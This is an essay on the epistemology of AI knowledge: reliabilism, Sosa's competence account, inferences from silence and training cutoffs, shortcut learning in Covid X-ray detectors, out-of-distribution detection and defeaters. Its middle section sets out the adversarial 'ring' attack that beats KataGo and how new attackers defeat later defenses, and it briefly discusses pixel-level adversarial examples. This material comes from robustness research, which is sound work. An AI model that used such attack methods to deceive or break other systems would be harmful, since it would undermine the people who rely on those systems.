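Suppose a classifier names the animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Daylight photographs make up 95% of its inputs, and it gets 99% of them right. The rest come from night cameras, and it gets only 20% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505

or about 95%. The classifier now receives a photograph taken at noon and correctly answers "fox". The reliability of the process behind this answer depends on how we describe it:

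| Description of the process | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Classifying any photograph the system receives | About 95% |
| Classifying a daylight photograph | 99% |
| Classifying this photograph | 100% |

The classifier's overall accuracy depends partly on its mix of inputs. If the owners install more night cameras, so that half of all photographs come from them, overall accuracy falls to 59.5%, even though the classifier has not changed and would process the noon photograph exactly as before. It would be strange if adding cameras on the other side of the forest could destroy its knowledge of this fox. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well supported this answer is.

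A ranger who hears only the word "fox", and does not know when the camera took the picture, should be about 95% confident that the picture shows a fox. If the ranger can see the time on the photograph, that confidence should be 99% for a picture taken by day and 20% for one taken at night.

The night photographs also show why a high overall score does not make every correct answer knowledge. Of 10,000 photographs, the classifier gets 9,405 right by day and 100 right by night. Of its 495 mistakes, 400 are on night photographs. It is therefore right 95% of the time overall but only 20% of the time at night. It is much more plausible that the classifier knows most of what it gets right by day and almost none of what it gets right by night than that it knows all of it.

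We have good reason to use narrower descriptions than "any photograph", but we also need a reason to stop narrowing. In 2004 the philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule. Roughly, we should take all the cases in which a system solves the same kind of problem in the same way, and divide them until no further factor affects accuracy. This rule separates daytime photographs from night-time ones. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that the division never stops early enough, because some factor nearly always separates the remaining right answers from the wrong ones. Every process then ends up with a reliability of either 100% or 0%.

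A looser rule seems more workable. We can separate one group of cases from another when a difference in the input or the processing explains the errors and would also predict errors on new photographs. Poor light meets this standard, while "the 95 daylight photographs it happened to get wrong" does not. The rule leaves borderline cases, such as photographs taken at dusk, and Conee and Feldman might reasonably say that it is not yet a theory. But it is often unclear whether a person knows what they saw at dusk, too, so some vagueness in the rule is acceptable.

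We also have to choose which outputs to count. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested language models on two technical tasks and assessed both their actions and their explanations. In compiler optimization (making programs run faster), success at acting was 31 percentage points higher than success at explaining. In tuning the settings used to train a machine-learning model, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. A model can therefore be reliable about what to do in one area and about why things happen in another, and we can't tell which from how coherent it sounds.

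### Skill, condition and situation

Ernest Sosa's account of knowledge depends less on choosing a percentage. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skillful shot can hit the target only because two gusts of wind cancelled out. The shot deserves full credit only if it hits *because* it was skillful. Similarly, Sosa holds that a subject knows something when the belief is true because of the subject's competence.

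Sosa divides competence into three parts, using driving as an example. A good driver has a skill, which remains even during sleep. To drive well at a given moment, the driver must also be in the right condition, such as awake and sober, and in the right situation, such as on a road that isn't covered in ice. Sosa developed this division for people, but it extends naturally to AI systems:

| Part of competence | The driver | What can go wrong in an AI system |
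|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows how to steer and brake | It never learned to recognize ambulances |
| Condition | Is awake and sober | Its camera has mud on the lens |
| Situation | Is on a dry, lit road | It must work in thick fog or in a country with unfamiliar road signs |

A blind spot is usually a gap in skill, and a defective input channel is usually a bad condition. Strange surroundings are a bad situation, although they can also reveal an unnoticed gap in skill. A system with a muddy lens keeps its skill, so cleaning the lens restores its full competence, but cleaning doesn't help a system that never learned about ambulances.

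Whether a fault lies in a system's condition or its situation sometimes depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If an upload fails, the language model is in good condition but in a bad situation, because no picture has reached it. The app as a whole is in bad condition, because one of its parts has failed. Either way, if the model describes the missing picture correctly, its success doesn't come from visual competence, so on Sosa's account the description is not visual knowledge.

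Sosa's account clearly implies that the classifier knows the animal in the daytime photograph is a fox, because its skill at recognizing animals by day explains its correct answer. Its failures at night do not change that explanation. The generality problem remains, since the relevant skill could be recognizing animals, recognizing them in daylight, or recognizing foxes. But experiments can help show what explains a success. Researchers can change only the fox in the picture and see whether the answer changes.

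### Superhuman Go programs and a simple trap

Go programs are a useful test because they combine great skill with a blind spot that beginners do not have. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, so players spend much of the game judging which groups can survive. The program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and later beat China's Ke Jie 3–0.

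Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Even with the head start, observers had thought one win would be a success for Shin.

Much weaker players can beat the Go program KataGo without a head start if they know a trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, and researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against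 KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists several positions in which KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits.

The attacker loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In games it loses to the attacker, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it loses the ring.

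KataGo's developers began training it on positions of this kind in December 2022, and it soon defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this defense and two others. The second defense alternated nine rounds of attack and defense. The third replaced KataGo's usual network, which combines information from neighboring points step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

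| Defense | Games won by a new attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses did help. One attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defense at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. However, a new attacker can usually find another version of the trick. People find the new versions similar to the old ones and no harder to defend against. KataGo's developer commented on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about this research, that several of the apparently new attacks still rely on rings.

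*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined both kinds of network and found that the combination recognized rings better. Tseng and colleagues describe that program as more robust but still vulnerable. All these results concern programs from 2022 to 2024. The update log on KataGo's training site includes announcements of stronger networks from March and April 2026, but no mention of tests against ring attacks.

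These results bear on each of the views above, although none of the papers discusses whether KataGo knows anything. The ring trick shows that an overall accuracy figure can mean little when someone else chooses the inputs. Large rings almost never occur in normal games, so KataGo's judgments about which groups will survive are excellent in those games. Against an opponent who builds every game around a ring, KataGo usually gets the decisive judgment wrong, because the range of positions is different even though its skill is the same.

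On Sosa's account, the fault is in KataGo's skill. KataGo receives the complete board, so it has no defective input channel. Ring positions also don't count as a bad situation, as an icy road does for a driver, because a Go player's job is to cope with whatever legal moves an opponent makes, and amateurs handle these positions easily.

It is harder to say whether KataGo knows that an *ordinary* group will survive. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs that learn by playing themselves acquire a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. If KataGo uses the same method on ordinary groups, I think its correct answers there can still count as knowledge, because people often rely on methods that work only within limits. Someone who judges a hill's distance by how sharp its outline looks will go wrong in fog, but can still know on a clear day that the hill is far away. KataGo's method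 is extremely reliable on groups that do not form rings, and its success with them is not an accident.

KataGo's estimate that it is winning depends on the fate of every large group on the board. When one of those groups is a ring, the blind spot makes the estimate worthless, even if KataGo judges every other group perfectly. The same kind of dependence leads a color-blind person to miss the numeral among the dots.

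### Why blind spots do most damage to knowledge of absence

Believing that a group is safe means believing that no sequence of moves can capture it. Beliefs that something does not exist are especially vulnerable to blind spots. A detector that stays quiet may have missed a hazard, but when it sounds an alarm, something set it off, and gaps elsewhere in its abilities do not make that alarm less trustworthy.

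We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose that a hazard is present 1% of the time and that the detector never gives a false alarm. Let p be the probability of a hazard beforehand, and m the share of hazards that the detector misses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hazard when there is no alarm is

P(hazard | no alarm) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

A good detector might miss 1% of hazards. A second detector might do just as well on most kinds of hazard but detect none of the remaining kinds, which make up a tenth of all hazards. It would miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of hazards overall, while a dead detector would miss all of them.

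| Detector | Hazards missed | Chance of a hazard when there is no alarm | Readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | About 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Blind to a tenth of hazards | 10.9% | About 0.11% | 99.89% |
| Dead | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The blind spot makes the remaining risk about 11 times as high, although it lowers the detector's accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Neither the first detector nor the second ever gives a false alarm, so their alarms are equally trustworthy.

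When the second detector gives no alarm, most of the remaining risk comes from hazards it cannot detect. The probability of such a hazard stays at about 0.1%, while the probability of all other hazards combined falls from 0.9% to about 0.009%. Someone who relies on this detector can therefore rule out the hazards it was built to find, but the claim that there is no hazard of any kind is much less secure.

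Like the freezer sensor stuck on "shut", the dead detector is usually right but provides no information. This is a problem for simple versions of reliabilism, which would normally count a process that is right 99% of the time as reliable. A reliabilist can reply that we should also test the detector on cases where there *is* a hazard, but that again requires choosing a range of cases. Sosa's account explains more directly why nobody can learn from this detector that a building is safe, since its silence does not result from any competence. People in the building may still have good reason to think it is safe, because hazards are rare.

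Blind spots differ in which claims they make unreliable. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested described pictures they had never received, so for systems like these, positive reports are the ones to distrust. A system that overlooks things will mostly be unreliable when it claims that something is absent, and many ordinary claims include a claim of absence. "There are three cars in the picture" implies that there is no fourth, and "all the patients recovered" implies that no patient failed to recover.

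### What a language model would have heard

People often draw conclusions from other people's silence. Most of us believe that no earthquake destroyed a major city yesterday, and our only evidence is that we have not heard of one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) that silence supports such a belief only if some people make it their business to report news of that kind, are good at discovering and publishing it, and have had enough time to do so. The person drawing the conclusion must also be likely to come across a report, and must not have come across one.

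Goldberg calls the central requirement coverage-reliability. A newspaper can print only true stories and still have poor coverage, in which case readers can trust its stories but can't conclude much from what it leaves out. KataGo's update log contains announcements of new networks, and no one would expect to read about failed defenses there. The absence of ring attacks from the log is therefore poor evidence about whether the newest networks are still vulnerable to them.

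Goldberg's book *Relying on Others* defends a version of reliabilism in which the reliability of processes in other people's minds can affect whether a belief is knowledge. This view suits inferences from silence particularly well. If reporters elsewhere have stopped doing their jobs, even a careful reader who follows the news every day may not know that nothing has happened.

Goldberg wrote his conditions for people, but they also show what goes wrong when a language model reasons about recent events. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text. Suppose a model's cutoff is in June 2026, and in August a user asks whether Shin Jin-seo has ever won a match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The model answers no because it has encountered no report of such a match. Journalists covered the match in July, but none of their reports could have reached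 the model. For events after June, its training data is like the dead detector, so the absence of reports should not change the probability it assigns to those events.

The same problem affects statements that do not look like claims of absence. "Maria Lopez runs the company" is true today only if nobody has replaced her. Suppose heads of companies like hers have a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. If she was in charge at the cutoff, the probability that she has left is 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three. A model that keeps giving her name becomes less reliable each year, even though the model has not changed. It may still know who ran the company at the cutoff.

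Silence can also be weak evidence about events shortly before the cutoff. People keep writing about an important event for months or years, so a model whose cutoff falls two weeks after it may have seen only a few reports. A model with a 2026 cutoff would very probably have seen news of a war between two large countries that began in 2024, so if it recalls none, it has good grounds for thinking that no such war began. It has much weaker grounds for thinking that no small-town mayor resigned that year, because such events get less coverage. A model may also fail to recall reports that were in its training data.

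A search tool gives a model access to events after its cutoff, and Goldberg's conditions then apply to the tool. If a search for Shin's match returns nothing, that is good evidence against the match only if the tool covers news about Go, includes recent pages and is working. A broken tool that returns an empty list for every query is like a dead detector. The model can check for this by searching for a recent event that certainly happened. If that search also returns nothing, the first empty list is not evidence about Shin's match.

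## Unfamiliar inputs and answers that are right by luck

A system can be right about almost every input it receives and still be right by luck in a particular case. Many philosophers explain this kind of luck through safety, the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. A belief is unsafe if the same way of forming it leads to a false belief in any nearby possible world, meaning any situation that could easily have arisen instead of the actual one. Anyone who reads the time from the stopped clock in the hallway has an unsafe belief.

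Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this condition to people who rely on machine learning. When a doctor believes whatever a detector reports, the belief is safe only if the output is true in all nearby situations in which the detector gives the same output. Vandenburgh argues that a system deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that high accuracy does not guarantee this.

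### A Covid detector that used the wrong features

Vandenburgh's main example comes from a real experiment. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of Covid detector that several research groups had published early in the pandemic. Their 112,120 chest X-rays of patients without Covid came from the US National Institutes of Health, and their 408 X-rays of patients with Covid came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and images on websites. The network could therefore learn to treat any difference between the two collections as a sign of whether a patient had Covid.

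*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the network had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the collections used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. So the network lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing outside those collections. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop.

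DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which parts of each X-ray most influenced the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image or the markers that show which side is left. The researchers tested the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The new marker multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of Covid by about a million, more than almost all of 1,000 random patch swaps did. The shoulders also tended to be higher in the positive images, and moving one patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from genuine signs of disease.

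Testing a detector at a new hospital does not always reveal such shortcuts. If men had Covid more often than women at both the old and new hospitals, a network that could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray would do better than chance at both hospitals without using any sign of Covid. DeGrave describes a similar problem in detectors of collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition.

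Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. But DeGrave and colleagues also trained their network on X-rays from a single region of Spain, and its performance still dropped sharply on images from elsewhere.

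### Statistical evidence and the right reasons

Suppose a version of this detector is highly accurate in practice but still relies partly on the position of the shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that its users may have justified true beliefs without knowledge, much like the person who reads the stopped clock. Reading a clock is normally a good method, and bad luck in the surroundings keeps it from giving knowledge in that case, whereas the detector's method itself depends on luck.

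Vandenburgh therefore also compares the detector with a hypothetical court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Someone who blamed the company for every such crash would be right about four times in five, but would not *know* in any one case that the company was responsible. Another company's bus could easily have caused the crash, and the evidence would have been the same, so the belief is unsafe.

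The Blue Bus case also suggests why accuracy might not be enough for trust. A court should look for a witness before it punishes the company, and many philosophers hold that we should not close any inquiry, or act on its answer, until we know the answer. Doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure, so this seems too strict for medicine. But they can treat a patient while leaving the diagnosis open, so the argument against closing an inquiry too early may still apply to doctors who would accept a detector's output as final.

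The comparison fits a model that never reports a rare disease. Like the dead hazard detector, such a model is usually right without responding to the individual case. The comparison fits the Covid detector less well, because that detector's output depends on each patient's X-ray and, to some extent, on the patient's lungs.

Another of Vandenburgh's examples raises a difficulty for the argument. Suppose a classifier distinguishes gulls from warblers by checking for water in the background. Vandenburgh holds that even a correct answer of "gull" is unsafe, because the classifier would have given the same answer for a warbler in front of the same water. But if warblers hardly ever appear in front of water, this picture could not *easily* have shown one. The answer then seems safe, although it did not depend on the bird. Vandenburgh acknowledges that animals and backgrounds are not independent,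 but suggests that we might treat them as if they were because we can change each separately. A simpler conclusion is that being safe and being right for the right reason are different requirements. On Sosa's account, the classifier does not know that the bird is a gull, because no skill at recognizing birds explains its answer.

An irrelevant feature can also affect a calculation without making the answer unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a tiny model that receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, the irrelevant y can change z from 1 to 1.3, but the model gives the right answer in all four cases. So a map that highlights a patient's shoulders is a good reason to test a detector on altered X-rays, but it does not prove that the detector's answers are unsafe.

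### SARS patients and fake barns

Safety can also depend on where people use a system. Vandenburgh considers a detector that reliably tells Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Its diagnoses can be reliable and safe where SARS is very rare. But Vandenburgh argues that where SARS is common, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS and received the same result.

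Suppose the detector gives a positive result for every patient with either disease and for nobody else. If s patients have SARS and c have Covid, the probability that a positive result comes from a SARS patient is

P(SARS | positive) = s / (s + c)

With one SARS patient for every 10,000 Covid patients, the probability of SARS given the detector's Covid output is about 0.01%, and with one for every four, it is 20%. Vandenburgh suggests that a possible error counts as nearby when its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. After an outbreak of SARS, a doctor may therefore no longer know that a particular patient has Covid, even though neither the patient nor the detector has changed.

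This suggestion makes safety easier to measure but hard to distinguish from reliability. In the hospital with many SARS patients, a fifth of the positive results are wrong, so a reliabilist who counts only that hospital's cases will also deny that the doctor knows. Whether a diagnosis counts as safe can also depend on how we divide up the possible errors. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and 50 rare diseases each account for 0.5% of positive results. None reaches the threshold, so every correct diagnosis counts as safe, although a quarter of positive results are wrong. We could avoid this by treating "some disease other than Covid" as a single possibility, but then safety just means that the output is very likely to be true.

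Vandenburgh compares the SARS case with an example from Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns, happens to look at one of the few real barns, and believes it is a barn. The driver has good eyesight and is right for the right reason, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, since the driver could easily have been looking at a façade. Vandenburgh suggests that generative AI could create real cases like this. If fake photographs become common enough on a social network, people who see a genuine photograph there can't know it is genuine without further evidence.

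Not everyone shares this judgment about the barn. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues presented such cases to members of the public in *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (2014). Participants tended to say that the driver knows, though less strongly than in ordinary cases of knowledge. Adding more fakes did not weaken this tendency, which is a problem for using the example to support Vandenburgh's argument, because that argument depends on how common the misleading cases are. Philosophers often present the verdict on fake barns as obvious, and these results suggest it isn't, though public opinion does not settle what knowledge is.

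Paulson (2024), in *Epistemic Reasons & Cognitive Self-Monitoring*, argues that knowledge comes in degrees and that this can reconcile the two sides of the fake-barn debate. Paulson also objects to any explanation of luck in terms of safety, on the grounds that it either gives the wrong verdicts or assumes the ideas about knowledge and good reasons that it is supposed to explain. Vandenburgh's approach is open to the second objection, because Vandenburgh accepts that we would have to check any formal measure of nearness against our existing judgments about which beliefs are safe.

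Someone who thinks the driver knows can still deny that the doctor does, because diagnosing Covid requires telling it from similar diseases, while recognizing a barn does not normally require telling it from a façade. The detector therefore lacks part of the skill it needs, while the driver is only in an unlucky place.

### Similar pictures and similar situations

Engineers can measure how similar two pictures are by comparing the color values of matching pixels. Vandenburgh gives two reasons why this distance can't be used to decide which errors are nearby. First, if a patient had stood a few centimeters to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel of the X-ray could have changed. (If a shirt has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black.) Second, if a hacker replaced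 a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the distance between the copy and the Covid patient's X-ray would be zero, but a great deal would have to change in an ordinary hospital for this to happen.

The same distinction matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Changing a single pixel can be enough. Measured in pixels, the altered pictures are extremely close to ordinary ones, but Vandenburgh argues that they threaten knowledge only where attacks are likely. People can be fooled in similar ways. A zoo could disguise mules as zebras and deceive most of its visitors, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras.

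On this view, a hospital can protect its doctors' knowledge by keeping attackers away from its image files, even if its classifier would fail under attack. Anyone can post a picture on a social network, so its classifiers may have to withstand attacks themselves. The ring attacks on KataGo fit this pattern too.

An adversarial example may also cast doubt on a model's ordinary correct answers. Vandenburgh mentions a picture that looks exactly like a horse but that a model classifies as a dog. If the model relies on the same patterns that people can't see when it correctly identifies dogs, it may be right for the wrong reason, even where nobody would attack it.

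### From the user's knowledge to the system's

Vandenburgh's conclusions are about users, and extending them to the systems themselves takes a separate argument. We can again assume that a system can have beliefs in an undemanding sense. The safety condition applies whether or not the believer is a person, because it concerns only the belief, how it was formed and what could easily have happened. If a SARS patient could easily have led the detector to the same belief, then the detector's belief is unsafe for the same reason as the doctor's. So if knowledge requires safety, the detector does not know that the patient has Covid either.

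The doctor's belief and the detector's can differ in safety when the doctor does more than repeat the output. A laboratory test that rules out SARS could make the doctor's belief safe while the detector's remains unsafe. Conversely, if the hospital's software sometimes shows results under the wrong name, the detector could have a safe belief about an X-ray while the doctor has an unsafe belief about the patient.

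It is also unclear what the detector believes. In the data that DeGrave and colleagues first used, "this patient has Covid" and "this image comes from the collection of published figures" were true of exactly the same X-rays, so training rewarded the network equally for detecting either. If its belief is about the collection, every positive result in a real hospital is false, even for patients who have Covid. The network partly uses the lungs, which suggests that this interpretation is too simple. But the interpretation shows that a system can give the right answer and lack knowledge because it has no belief about the matter at all. This is a different failure from having an unsafe belief.

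Vandenburgh's argument about when to stop investigating is harder to extend to AI systems. An X-ray classifier cannot order another test, so a rule about when to stop does not apply to it. The rule fits an AI agent better if the agent can choose between acting now and checking further.

### How a system might recognize an unfamiliar input

A system could avoid some lucky answers by recognizing out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the cases it was trained on, and passing them to a person. Flagging an input as unfamiliar could also act as a defeater for the system's answer. Accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar inputs. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 93% on familiar material but 58% and 42% on two sets of unfamiliar material.

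A simple way to detect such inputs is to use a classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives each possible label k a score f_k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_r e^(f_r)

If a picture scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is about 88%. The method flags an input as unfamiliar if its highest probability is below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

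Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this method measures the wrong thing, namely how clearly one label beats the others. An airplane can look much more like a cat than a dog to a classifier without being either. Across 14 image classifiers, methods based on such scores failed to flag more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also wrongly flag some familiar images, such as a picture of both a cat and a dog, where the classifier is uncertain because two labels fit.

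An older result explains why confidence can even grow as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change along straight lines. If we multiply all the numbers in an input x by an ever larger factor α, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score has the form

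f_k(αx) = α(V_k · x) + a_k

where V_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore almost always keeps growing, and softmax turns a large gap into near certainty. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

The proof does not directly apply to ordinary images, because pixel values have a maximum, and it does not cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The problem is also avoidable. Hein and colleagues showed that another type of network, which compares each input with stored training examples, gives all labels nearly equal probability far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to a network prevents arbitrarily high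 confidence in the original classes.

### Measuring distance inside the network

Another method ignores the labels and measures how unusual an input looks inside the network. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested a version that needs only a collection of familiar inputs. An encoder turns each of these inputs into a list of numbers, z. The method calculates the average list, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. It then gives each new input a score called the squared Mahalanobis distance:

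S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The score is high when an input differs from the average in ways that familiar inputs rarely do. Suppose one number usually varies by about 10 and another by about 1, independently of each other. A difference of 5 in the first number adds only (5/10)² = 0.25 to the score, while the same difference in the second adds (5/1)² = 25. Inputs with scores above a threshold count as unfamiliar.

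Barkley and colleagues found that this works much better with larger encoders. They tested three sizes of DINOv3, an image encoder. The table shows AUCs, which here give the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one.

| Familiar images / unfamiliar images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
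| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The method also works on text. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it scored 0.903 at separating the kinds of user request in a standard set from other requests. A more complicated method did about equally well with the largest models. The simpler method took about 5 milliseconds per request, so a system could run it before answering.

In these tests, "familiar" means similar to a collection that the researchers chose. The encoder may have seen plenty of images like the "unfamiliar" ones during training. A warning is therefore useful for showing that an input is unusual for a particular task, but the model may still handle that input well. For example, it may correctly diagnose a patient from an X-ray taken on a new scanner.

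The opposite error is more serious. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. The Mahalanobis method separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger models reduce this problem but have not removed it. Li and colleagues estimated the best result any method could achieve with a very large encoder from the previous DINO generation by training a classifier on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images of a hard test. A real detector could not train on the unfamiliar images. Even with that advantage, the classifier's AUC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1, because the encoder represented some familiar and unfamiliar images too similarly.

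The SARS case could be just as hard. Training a detector only on Covid patients and healthy people doesn't require it to learn how Covid differs from SARS. If the network represents the two diseases in the same way, no measure of distance inside it can reveal that a patient has SARS. A warning based on such a measure would then fail in the case where Vandenburgh says the detector's users lack knowledge.

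### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending a paper from 2022, studied whether this difficulty is a matter of principle. In their setup, a detector trains only on familiar examples. It then faces a mixture in which an unknown share π of the inputs is unfamiliar:

D = (1 − π) D_familiar + π D_unfamiliar

The system has to label familiar inputs correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a given range of situations if some training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best achievable result in every situation in that range.

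Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if we allow every possible situation, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The SARS case helps show why. Suppose some X-rays look exactly the same whether the patient has Covid or SARS. The detector should answer "Covid" if most patients with such X-rays have Covid, and flag the X-rays as unfamiliar if most have SARS. But the training data contains no SARS patients and is identical in both situations, so no method can learn which response is right.

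Fang and colleagues also proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they don't overlap with familiar ones at all. They found conditions under which it can be learned, for instance when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learning, and several of the negative results become positive. Roughly, they let the amount of training data needed depend on the situation, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every situation. This cannot help when Covid and SARS X-rays look identical, because more X-rays of Covid patients would not show how many patients have SARS. A hospital can find that out by giving laboratory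 tests to a random sample of the patients whom the detector diagnoses with Covid.

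## What an undermining defeater is for a machine

A warning that an X-ray looks unfamiliar does not show that a classifier's diagnosis is false. It is a reason to stop relying on the classifier for that X-ray, which makes it an undermining defeater. The standard account of such defeaters comes from the American philosopher John Pollock. The philosopher Mona Simion, in *Defeat*, gives Pollock's definition in roughly this form:

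d defeats e's support for p if e is a reason to believe p, but e and d together are not

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that p is false. In an example from Graham and Lyons's *The Structure of Defeat*, Carol sees what looks like an apple, picks it up and finds that it feels like polished stone. Its feel is a reason to believe that it isn't an apple.

An undermining defeater instead weakens or removes the support that e gives p. Suppose an object looks red, and someone then learns that red lights are shining on it. The lights are no reason to believe the object is some other color. But it might look red even if it were white, so its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red.

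### A camera that reports a clear lane

Suppose a self-driving car's camera reports that the lane ahead is clear, and that lanes like this one are clear 90% of the time. A working camera reports "clear" in 98% of cases where the lane is clear and in 2% of cases where something blocks it. A stuck camera always reports "clear". If q is the probability, before the report, that the camera is stuck, then Bayes' rule gives

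P(clear | report) = 0.9(0.98(1 − q) + q) / [0.9(0.98(1 − q) + q) + 0.1(0.02(1 − q) + q)]

| Probability that the camera is stuck | Probability that the lane is clear | Probability that something blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.946 | 5.4% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 10% |

If the camera is certainly stuck, its report doesn't change the probability that the lane is clear. The lane is still probably clear, but only because most lanes are. So an undermining defeater can remove all the support that one source gives a belief without making the belief improbable. It can still matter a great deal in practice, since the risk of hitting something here is about 44 times as high as with a working camera.

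If there is a 50% chance of a fault, the report is still a reason to believe that the lane is clear, but a weaker one. Pollock's definition does not fit this case well because it covers only defeaters that remove a reason completely. Graham and Lyons note that Pollock corrected this in later work. Simion proposes that a defeater is a fact the subject is in a position to know that lowers the probability of p on the subject's evidence. On that view, even a 1% chance of a fault is a defeater, though a very weak one.

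Now suppose that the camera works, but that the car also has a radar. The radar is exactly as accurate as the camera, its errors are independent of the camera's, and it reports an object in the lane. The two reports cancel out, so the probability that the lane is clear falls from 0.998 to 0.9. This is the same figure as for the stuck camera, although the radar's report is a rebutting defeater. The difference appears only when we also consider what happens without a camera report:

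| | No other signal | Warning that the camera is stuck | Radar reports an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Camera reports "clear" | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

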